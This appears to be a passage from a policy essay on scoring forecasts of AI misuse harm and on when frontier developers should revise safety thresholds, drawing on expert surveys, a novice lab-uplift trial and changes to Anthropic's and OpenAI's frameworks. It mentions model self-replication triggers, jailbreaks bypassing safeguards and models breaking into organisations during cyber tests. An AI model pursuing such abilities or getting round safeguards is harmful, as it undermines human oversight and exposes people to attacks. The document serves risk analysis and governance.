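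Mueller's complaint still has some force for extinction forecasts. If 29 experts each give a 10% chance of extinction by AI in the next decade, their forecasts count as one because the same outcome will settle them all. A forecaster who repeated the claim every decade would need 290 years to collect 29 failures. Because nobody can usefully score these forecasts by waiting, the way to hold forecasters to account is to ask them for probabilities of smaller events that should come first, many of which will be settled within a year or two.

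### How large a discount is fair

A record of false alarms does justify believing a warner less. The size of the discount depends on how often warnings appear when there is no danger:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before it × (share of real dangers that draw a warning ÷ share of false ones that do)

Suppose that, before hearing any warnings, someone gives a new technology a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If people raise the alarm about 90% of real dangers and 30% of harmless technologies, a warning should raise this estimate to about 6%. If they also raise the alarm about 90% of harmless technologies, a warning gives no information and the estimate should stay at 2%. Past false alarms can therefore justify ignoring a new warning and relying on other evidence, but they don't show that the technology is safe.

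Nobody knows the real shares, for the reason Alexander gives. Palladium's history suggests that the share for harmless technologies has been high since 1918. Commercial motives push it higher when the warning comes from a company. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), a report on a Vienna conference marking von Foerster's date, notes that talk of doom can advertise a technology's power. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, similarly argues that apocalyptic ideas help AI companies raise capital. A warning from a company that would gain from sounding alarmed whatever its tests showed is weaker evidence than one from an outsider with nothing to sell.

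Developers' routine announcements should count for much less for the same reason. Readers learn little about a particular model from a label that a company gives to nearly every new flagship model, as OpenAI has done with High in biology. The Critical finding for Astra is more informative because it was OpenAI's first use of that label and came with published test results.

Failed predictions are a reason to discount a warner's word, but not evidence that others can examine. The break-in at Hugging Face and the Active Site trial can be assessed without relying on anyone's reputation for forecasting, and the trial's result was awkward for the warners. Doubts about the predicted dates don't remove the case for preparing, either. Marcus rejects the short timelines and thinks the people who promoted them did damage, yet he wants society to work much harder on AI safety. "Even if we have 10-20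 years," he writes, "it's not a lot."

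## Harm forecasts recorded before a threshold is met

A pre-registered harm forecast is a dated statement, made before a model meets a threshold, of what harm should follow and how often, so that it can later be scored. The best-known warnings about AI could not be proved wrong because the people who gave them named no date or probability. A developer making such a forecast might write in 2026 that if a model with a given ability goes on open sale, attackers will carry out about three attacks of a stated kind in 2028. If 2028 then passed without one, the developer would need to explain an outcome to which its forecast had given only a 5% chance.

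### Why the figures have to come first

The likelihood ratio is calculated from a harm rate for each side, and people who choose the rates after seeing the record can get almost any ratio they like. Someone who believed in May 2025 that a catastrophe was likely within a year can say in December 2026 that they always meant one catastrophe in fifty years. At that rate, the probability of 18 months without a catastrophe is 97%, so the record seems to support their view. The new rate may be right, but the 18 months are not a test of it, because the person chose it to fit them.

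Sceptics who think a developer set a threshold too low can also describe any later attack as ordinary crime that would have happened anyway, unless they said beforehand how much ordinary crime they expected. A fair test therefore needs them to record their expected rate too.

The companies gave no harm rates with their announcements, so the closest substitutes are estimates from researchers who surveyed experts or modeled the risk.

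### What experts forecast for 2028

The fullest attempt to record such forecasts for biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, which supplied the epidemic rates used in earlier calculations. The Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Among the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI models had shown some new ability. The scenarios placed these demonstrations in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Institute's summary of the study.

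| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most experts thought that AI would reach the abilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. But the Institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second ability, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. The condition attached to the 1.5% forecast therefore came true about five years earlier than most participants expected.

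A quiet 2026 does not necessarily count against the 1.5% forecast, which is for 2028. The forecast also covers more than AI-assisted attacks. In a later survey on the same kind of outbreak, the Institute explained that "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. If that definition applies to both surveys, a leak that killed 200,000 people in 2028 would count even if nobody involved had used AI, but an AI-assisted attack that killed 50,000 would not. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that one year will be only very weak evidence for the lower forecast.

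Another problem with the 0.4% forecast is that it assumes developers of the most capable models keep them closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In 2028 the American rule will cover only federally funded buyers, and open-weight models will probably still trail the best closed ones by months. Conditions in 2028 will likely fall somewhere between the scenarios, so people will be able to argue about which figure to judge the experts by.

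### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

In August 2025 the Institute got a chance to check forecasts against a result, when Active Site told it about the trial of novices in the laboratory, which was then under way. Before anyone knew the results, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete the three core tasks, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

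| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help and overestimated how many people would finish. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. However, Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy because each group had so few people.

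The Institute had also asked respondents to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

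The 30 who didn't change their minds may have thought that most of the risk comes from laboratory accidents or trained biologists, in which case a trial of beginners has little bearing on it. The other answers suggest that many forecasters did see the risk this way. For a hypothetical repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus implied only about a doubling of the risk. If half the participants succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

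Answers like these are valuable because people commit to them before the evidence arrives. If Active Site's second trial finds that a quarter of the AI group succeeds, anyone can compare the forecasters' new estimates with what they said they would conclude from such a result.

The two studies also give a reason for caution about such commitments. In the first, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second, yet the median forecaster still gave 0.3%, even though the second study defined harm more widely. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the panels were different and some people in the second may not have known about the o3 result. But people considering a hypothetical may overstate how much they would change their forecasts if it happened.

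The experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test, and later overestimated how much it would help beginners. Quoting only one of these errors can make them look complacent or alarmist. Both errors came to light within a year or so because the forecasts could be checked against a test or a trial.

### Models that turn capability into expected harm

Survey respondents have to judge directly how a test score bears on the risk of an epidemic, whereas quantitative risk models split that judgment into parts. Murray and colleagues describe a six-step method. Researchers choose the kinds of attack to study, describe each as a chain of events, and estimate the harm it does without AI. They then pick a measurable indicator, such as a benchmark score, and ask experts how each level of that score would change each link in the chain. Finally, they combine the answers. Because the experts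 give ranges, a computer draws many random combinations from them and adds up the results, which gives a spread of possible yearly damage instead of a single figure.

The output is a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, there is a 90% chance that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". If researchers write this down before any model reaches the score, and also say when the damage should appear, it can serve as a pre-registered forecast.

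Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated yearly damage as Anterola and colleagues do, but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, giving four factors. Their indicators were scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine cases, the AI available at the time already raised the estimated damage. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase, so AI seems to make attacks both more numerous and more effective.

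The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and their estimates varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The language models often predicted smaller increases than the human experts did. The forecast therefore depends a good deal on which people or models supply the estimates, and the researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They publish the figures so that critics can identify which estimates they dispute.

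Righetti did the same for epidemics started by lone attackers, and put his model online so that readers can substitute their own assumptions. His overall estimate is nearly useless as a forecast to check against events, because even at the higher of his two risk levels, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic. The model's components are more useful for this because some of them predict more frequent events. His central figures imply that two or three people a year begin a serious attempt, in which case a year with no attempts has only about a 7% chance.

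### How far apart two forecasts must be

Suppose that an observer wants a period without events to shift the odds by 10 to 1. The ratio from the earlier formula is exp((r1 − r2)T), where r1 and r2 are the higher and lower rates and T is the time in years. Setting it equal to 10 and taking logarithms gives

(r1 − r2)T = ln(10) ≈ 2.3

A period without events clearly distinguishes the two hypotheses only if someone who thinks the danger is real expects at least about 2.3 more events over that period than someone who thinks it isn't. Nobody seriously forecasts two extra epidemics with 100,000 deaths every year, so one year without a catastrophe isn't enough. A year without precursors, the smaller and more frequent events that should come first if the danger is real, can distinguish them.

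The first row of the table below uses the Institute's figures. The row on science graduates uses the two rates from different parts of Righetti's report, and the remaining rows are invented.

| Event | Lower rate per year | Higher rate per year | Quiet time needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% chance | 1.5% chance | About 190 years |
| AI-assisted attack that kills ten or more | 0.05 | 0.3 | About 9 years |
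| Serious attempt by a science graduate to make a dangerous virus | 0.02 | 0.6 | About 4 years |
| Arrest of an untrained person who made progress in the laboratory with a model's help | 0.5 | 3 | About 11 months |

The count of a frequent event will often be above zero, and forecasters then need a ratio for any number of events, k:

likelihood ratio for the lower rate = exp((r1 − r2)T) × (r2 ÷ r1) raised to the power k

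In the last row, a year with no arrests would favour the lower rate by 12 to 1. One arrest would still favour it by 2 to 1, but two would favour the higher rate by 3 to 1. Precursors can therefore either support a warning or count against it within a year or two.

Forecasters can use a precursor, such as arrests for trying to make a virus, to estimate the risk of a catastrophe only if they state how the two are linked, for example that one attempt in 300 produces a finished virus. They should record that link along with the rates, because wars and cyberattacks both suggest that small events may have different causes from large ones. If the predicted arrests never happen, the estimated risk of catastrophe should fall in proportion to how much of it depended on the kind of people who would have been arrested.

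Cybercrime is a good place to start because losses occur every day. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the cybercrime losses Americans would report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022.

| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
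|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts specify dates, amounts and an official source, and the first will soon be resolved. They are still hard to use as a test of AI's effect. The two scenarios describe how far AI has come by 2030, so nobody will know until then which scenario's forecasts apply. A bigger problem is that reported losses were already growing by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast for rapid AI progress. A rise to $60 billion would look alarming but would be slower than the recent trend. The forecasts also lack the no-AI baseline needed to isolate AI's effect, since even the "slow progress" scenario assumes that AI is already a capable assistant.

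### What a sound forecast contains

A forecast with a number, a date and a stake can still fail as a test if people can't agree on what caused the harm. According to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in 2017 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Covid-19 caused that many casualties in time, but nobody could agree on its cause. By April 2020, Ostertag had asked in *All We Have Is Each Other* whether the pandemic was a case of bioerror or a result of people crowding out other species and catching their viruses.

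In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker admits that neither he nor his opponent had expected events to be "so causally ambiguous", and that they had set no rigorous criteria. They eventually settled the bet using the criterion and deadline from a question about the virus's origin on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Pinker won, but he concedes that this doesn't resolve the scientific question.

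The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) opened in February 2025 and concerns a widespread outbreak of disease from an engineered pathogen in people, animals or plants before 1 January 2030. To count an outbreak, the organisers require at least two declarations from listed sources, or a credible admission by whoever was responsible. They exclude any finding about covid-19. The criteria don't cover AI's role, so an outbreak in 2028 that met them would resolve the question to "yes" whether or not an AI model had helped to make the pathogen. The result would therefore provide little evidence about the companies' thresholds.

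Forecasts about AI misuse need a separate rule for deciding whether a model contributed to the harm. Without one, the alleged ricin plot in India could be counted either way, because press reports mention ChatGPT but the investigators' statement, as quoted, does not. A workable rule would rely on court records, or on an investigation with access to both the suspect's devices and the AI company's logs. It would also specify how to resolve the forecast if that evidence never becomes available.

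Small differences in wording can decide whether an event fulfils a forecast. In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Without the written criterion, both sides could have cited the event as support.

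The time limit has to allow for the delay before attackers are ready, and the safeguards have to match something that could really exist. An example for a novice threshold in biology might look like this, with invented rates:

| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | An open-weight model passes the tests on which Anthropic based its CB-1 judgement |
| Harm | Police charge someone with no training in biology who used a model's help to make, or nearly make, a dangerous pathogen or toxin |
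| Period | Two years, starting eight months after the condition is met |
| Rate if the threshold is right | 3 cases a year |
| Rate if the threshold is too low | 0.5 cases a year |
| Rarer harm | Yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack with over 10,000 deaths: 1% against 0.2% |
| Safeguards assumed | The American screening policy of November 2026 and no wider legal requirement |
| Judges | Three named people outside the AI companies, using court records; cases still undecided after a year do not count |

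If two years passed without a case, the record would favour "too low" by about 150 to 1, assuming every case would become public. If police or prosecutors kept half of them secret, both rates of public cases would halve and the ratio would drop to about 12 to 1, so the forecasters should also write down their guess at that share. Two years will almost certainly be too short to settle the row on the rarer harm. The forecast should still include it because the threshold is meant to guard against that harm, and because arrests alone would hardly justify a safeguard that costs billions.

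### Forecasts that prevent themselves

A forecast of three cases a year might become a self-defeating prophecy if governments respond by tightening DNA screening. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a separate figure for each level of safeguards, as the Institute's experts did with 1.25% and 0.4%. If governments act, only the lower figure can be scored, and the higher one stays untested.

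Evidence of safeguards at work can help show whether they prevented the forecast harm. If screening is stopping attackers, suppliers should be flagging orders that turn out to have no legitimate purpose, and the forecast can include how many to expect. Prevention is a good explanation for the absence of attacks if suppliers flag these orders at the predicted rate. It is a poor one if they flag none, although screening may also have discouraged people from placing orders at all.

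A forecaster who fears that publicity will change the outcome could deposit a sealed copy of the forecast with a third party, to be opened on the closing date. This prevents publicity from affecting the outcome but also keeps the warning secret, which makes sense for a minor precursor and hardly ever for a mass-casualty attack.

### Reasons to stay vague

Companies and experts have good reasons not to give numbers. If a developer wrote that its model would lead to three attacks a year, victims' lawyers would quote the forecast after an attack, and critics would quote it if no attacks came. Writing "significantly increases the risk" avoids both problems. Vague forecasting predates AI. Righetti cites a description of much of the literature on terrorism as "rather vague and imprecise predictions".

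A forecast that gives a probability can still be hard to check if it doesn't define the event precisely. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether the forecast event happened depends on how large an attack has to be to count.

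Scoring rules reward forecasters for giving honest numbers. A common rule gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened, so over many questions they do best by stating their real beliefs. The reward is weak for rare events. An expert who believes the risk of an epidemic in a given year is 1.5% but says 0.3% to seem moderate scores 0.012 points better in a year without one, and will probably never see the epidemic that would expose the understatement. Questions about arrests, flagged orders and trial results are resolved often enough for the score to matter.

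Someone other than the developer may therefore have to supply the figures. Forecasters on anonymous panels can be frank more easily, but they don't put their reputations at risk. A regulator could also require a forecast rate of harm whenever a company declares a threshold met. Readers can refuse to give credit for a forecast without a rate, whatever happens afterwards.

### Probabilities too small to judge

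People have little practice in telling a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, and this shows in the surveys. Before the Active Site results, the middle half of the 77 forecasters gave outbreak risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the results and one another's answers, but people who have read the same numbers tend to converge whether or not the numbers are right.

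*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces results from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants debated before giving their final answers, but superforecasters and experts still disagreed. The median superforecaster put the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030 at 0.25%, and the median expert put it at 1.22%. If no such pathogen appears by then, both groups will have little reason to change their minds, because the superforecasters' median gave that outcome only about 1.01 times the probability that the experts' median did.

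How a question is asked seems to matter as much as who answers it. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%.

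The Institute's 2026 panel considered a much lower bar, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Its median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and apparently placed about a quarter of that probability, or roughly 15%, before 2031. Part of the gap between the panels arises because the 18 risks overlap and MIT's definition also covers intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which nobody could score with confidence. Even so, the two panels can hardly both be well calibrated when one gives the larger harm a much higher probability.

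Checking such estimates against the past doesn't help much, since a record with almost no events fits nearly all of them. Picking the best forecasters doesn't help much yet either, because the 15 people who best predicted the Active Site results are a small group and have been tested on only one trial. It is more useful to have the same people forecast the parts of the problem that will soon have answers. After the 2025 results were known, the Institute asked them again what share of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026. The median answer was 7%, and the middle half of the answers ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. Repeating the eight-week laboratory trial could show that forecast to be wrong.

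## When the evidence justifies moving a threshold

A failed forecast should change what people believe about a threshold, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should move it. Someone who thinks a threshold is probably too low may still want to keep it, because raising it by mistake could kill thousands of people, while keeping it unnecessarily wastes money.

### The cost of each mistake

If a developer keeps a threshold that is too low, it imposes restrictions that prevent no harm. Releases come later, filters block legitimate research, and people wait longer for discoveries the model would have helped make. Safeguards also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of agents uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a developer raises a threshold that was right, it avoids these problems but allows the harm that the safeguards would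 have prevented.

Let p be the probability that the threshold is right, K the yearly cost of the restrictions, and H the yearly harm they prevent if it is right. The expected cost of each choice, compared with choosing correctly, is

keeping the threshold: (1 − p) × K

raising the threshold: p × (H − K)

The second line subtracts K because lifting the restrictions saves their cost even when doing so is a mistake. The two costs are equal when p = K ÷ H, so the developer should keep the threshold as long as p is higher.

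### A quiet period and a large trial

Suppose a threshold concerns help for novices in biology. If the threshold is right, an unrestricted model doubles the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, from 0.3% to 0.6%. If it is too low, the risk stays at 0.3%. The difference is 300 expected deaths a year, so H is $3 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. If the restrictions cost $250 million a year, they break even when the probability that the threshold is right is one in 12, or 8.3%.

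An observer who starts at 50% could receive three kinds of evidence. The first is 18 months without an epidemic. The second is the Active Site result, which favoured no effect over a doubling of novices' success by about 2.6 to 1. The third is a hypothetical trial with 300 people in each group, in which 20 succeed with AI and 20 without. Such a trial would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

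| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for "too low" | Probability that the threshold is right | Expected yearly cost of keeping it | Expected yearly cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 50% | $125 million | $1.38 billion |
| 18 quiet months | 1.005 | 49.9% | $125 million | $1.37 billion |
| Active Site's result | 2.6 | 28% | $181 million | $764 million |
| Imaginary larger trial | 12 | 7.5% | $231 million | $206 million |

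The quiet period changes the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. Reaching the break-even point would take about 800 years without an epidemic, and longer if safeguards were on throughout. After 18 months, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on what the observer believed beforehand and on the two costs. If the restrictions cost $2 billion a year, the break-even point would be 67%, and the developer should have raised the threshold before the period began.

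The larger trial narrowly changes the decision, but it would not if the epidemic were worse. Righetti assumes that an engineered epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average, which would raise H to $75 billion and lower the break-even point to one in 300. Because 7.5% is well above that point, the developer should still keep the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that doubling novices' success doubles the whole risk, though novices would not carry out every attack. A trial covers only the models tested, and Anthropic (2026) complained that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A developer could reasonably use the result to raise the threshold to the tested model's ability, but no further.

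Whether $10 million is the right value for a life, and whether an uncertain risk deserves extra weight, are value judgements, which no record of attacks can settle. Koessler and colleagues list three such judgements behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about both.

### How developers have changed their thresholds

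Developers have already revised their frameworks many times. Of the reasons they gave for the changes below, none was that no attack had occurred.

| Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: a model's ability to survive and copy itself online prompts more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | Looser | Lower risk than first thought |
| Anthropic, March 2025: new threshold for help to states' weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
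| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Low risk from insiders |
| Anthropic, February 2026: unconditional pledge to hold models back replaced by conditional ones | Looser | Difficulty of measurement, politics, limits of acting alone |
| Anthropic, February 2026: cyber category removed | Looser | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, July 2026: AI research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Narrower | Difficulty of definition |
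| OpenAI, August 2026: revision of its framework announced, with stronger safeguards in the meantime | Stricter so far | Rising risk |

The largest change was Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models when it has a clear lead, and when all its main competitors can show that they have contained the risk. It says it may also pause in other cases.

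Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by saying that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that they are safe, but the tests can't establish that they are dangerous either. It did not claim that the risk was low. It had expected thresholds to persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain findings persuaded few. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards for later levels that no company could build alone.

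The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The argument may be right about how a company should act, but it gives no reason to think the thresholds were too low. Anthropic kept most of them in some form and changed what follows when a model meets them.

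Anthropic's removal of the cyber category is harder to defend. The old policy had postponed setting a cyber threshold because it was not yet clear where one should lie. The announcement of the rewrite does not mention the category, and the policy's changelog only refers readers to that announcement. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities but has not committed to acting on the results. Within months of the rewrite, its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

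Anthropic's two claims of low risk relied more on reasoning than on new measurements. In 2024 it wrote that it had chosen the self-replication trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more, and that it now believed the ability at that level did not require ASL-3. In 2025 it argued that large numbers of people would get access without safeguards through a jailbreak sooner than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. It made the 2025 change eight days before it activated ASL-3. The reasoning may be sound, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if the original standard had been easy to meet.

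The AI research threshold has a better record. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 because, according to its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), readers had found the wording ambiguous, and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI makes it far faster than it would otherwise have been. This narrower definition could have let Anthropic avoid declaring the threshold met, but it did so on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. That judgment is compatible with a declaration about future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering changing its policy again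 to preserve human control over the development of new models.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave rising danger as its reason for planning to "evolve" its framework, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

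These steps tighten the safeguards but leave the thresholds unspecified. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how capable future systems can be, and said these limits "can evolve" as confidence in safety techniques increases. It also wrote that pausing in September had carried "a real competitive cost", but it used this to argue for standards that bind every developer, not for weaker standards of its own.

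The pattern extends beyond these two companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

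### Lines that always move and lines that never can

If a developer raises a threshold every time a model meets it, the threshold never leads to any action, even though each decision can look reasonable by itself. When a model meets the threshold, keeping it would delay a product with known customers, while the harm is still hypothetical, so the people deciding are likely to overestimate K and underestimate H. NASA officials did something similar with the shuttle's O-rings, accepting a little more erosion after each safe landing.

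The errors also accumulate. Suppose a developer raises five thresholds in succession, each time with an 80% chance of being right. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five decisions was a mistake. Since a stronger model will usually have all the abilities of a weaker one, an early mistake still matters after the fifth decision.

The opposite mistake is to set a threshold that no evidence could raise. Its defenders can attribute every year without harm to safeguards and every trial that finds little danger to outdated models. A rule that requires safeguards until a developer can rule out the danger may have this effect, because test scores no longer provide the reassurance they once did. The restrictions then become permanent by default, and the developer's staff may come to treat the label as a formality.

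Koessler and colleagues think that stating an acceptable level of risk in advance would make it harder to decide after the fact that a newly discovered risk is tolerable, and would avoid locking in safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes any weakening visible, but they scored every company below 25% on defining one.

### Rules for revising a threshold

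A developer can avoid both failures by publishing the threshold together with the evidence that would justify raising or lowering it. The entries below are one possible set for the novice threshold in the example, with invented trial sizes and time limits.

| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| A trial with at least 300 people in each group finds no benefit from AI, using the best model available at the start with its filters off | Recalculates p, and raises the threshold to that model's ability if p is below K ÷ H |
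| A trial of the same size finds that a model below the threshold doubles novices' success | Recalculates p for that model, and lowers the threshold if p is above K ÷ H |
| A period passes without an attack | Updates p by the calculated amount and nothing more |
| A serious incident involves a model below the threshold | Adds safeguards at once, for six months, while it investigates |
| A competitor releases a similar model without safeguards | Leaves the threshold where it is, and explains any change in its own release plans separately |

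The last entry matters because a competitor's release can change how much good a safeguard does without changing how dangerous the ability is. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, H is smaller for one company acting alone but unchanged for the industry as a whole. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic partly follows this rule by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Readers can then see when the company has judged a risk to be high and gone ahead anyway, which quietly raising the threshold would hide.

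The same standard of evidence should apply in both directions. If 20 successes in each group are enough to count as evidence against a danger, then 40 successes with AI and 20 without should count as evidence for it. That result would favour a doubling over no effect by about 43 to 1. The developer can't demand a large trial before tightening a rule and then relax it on the strength of an argument. The probability required for each decision can still differ, since K ÷ H already allows for one mistake being worse than the other.

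The timing of changes also needs a rule. If a change that loosens a threshold or its safeguards applied only to models whose training began afterwards, a company could not use it to release a finished model. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have applied its May 2025 exclusion of insiders from ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

Outside review is the least developed part of current practice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on how the company updates and approves its rules. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally if the report both covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits important information, or if the Trust requests a review. The November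 declaration concerned future models, so it is unclear whether it requires a review when the Trust has not requested one.

Anthropic's rules already bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company and let them publish their criticisms. Extending these rules to threshold changes would be a small step. The reviewers would need to see the developer's estimates of p, K and H, because any of the three could lead to the conclusion that a threshold is "too strict". Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk, and Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company may exceed. Enforcing that minimum would prevent companies from dropping below it in response to a careless competitor.

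A public record of changes would let outsiders check whether a developer had followed its own rules, and Anthropic keeps one for its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal set in February 2026, to build a method for finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in the company's public reward programme. It also gives the target date, January 2027, and the date in October when the company judged the goal complete. Anthropic also promises to try not to make its goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That promise does not cover thresholds, which a developer has more reason to weaken, because meeting a threshold can delay a product while missing a goal is only embarrassing.

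Emergency measures also need an end date. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its rules within weeks, which was sensible because a trial would have taken far longer. If such measures expire after a fixed period unless the investigation confirms the danger, a developer can act quickly on weak evidence without making the restrictions permanent.
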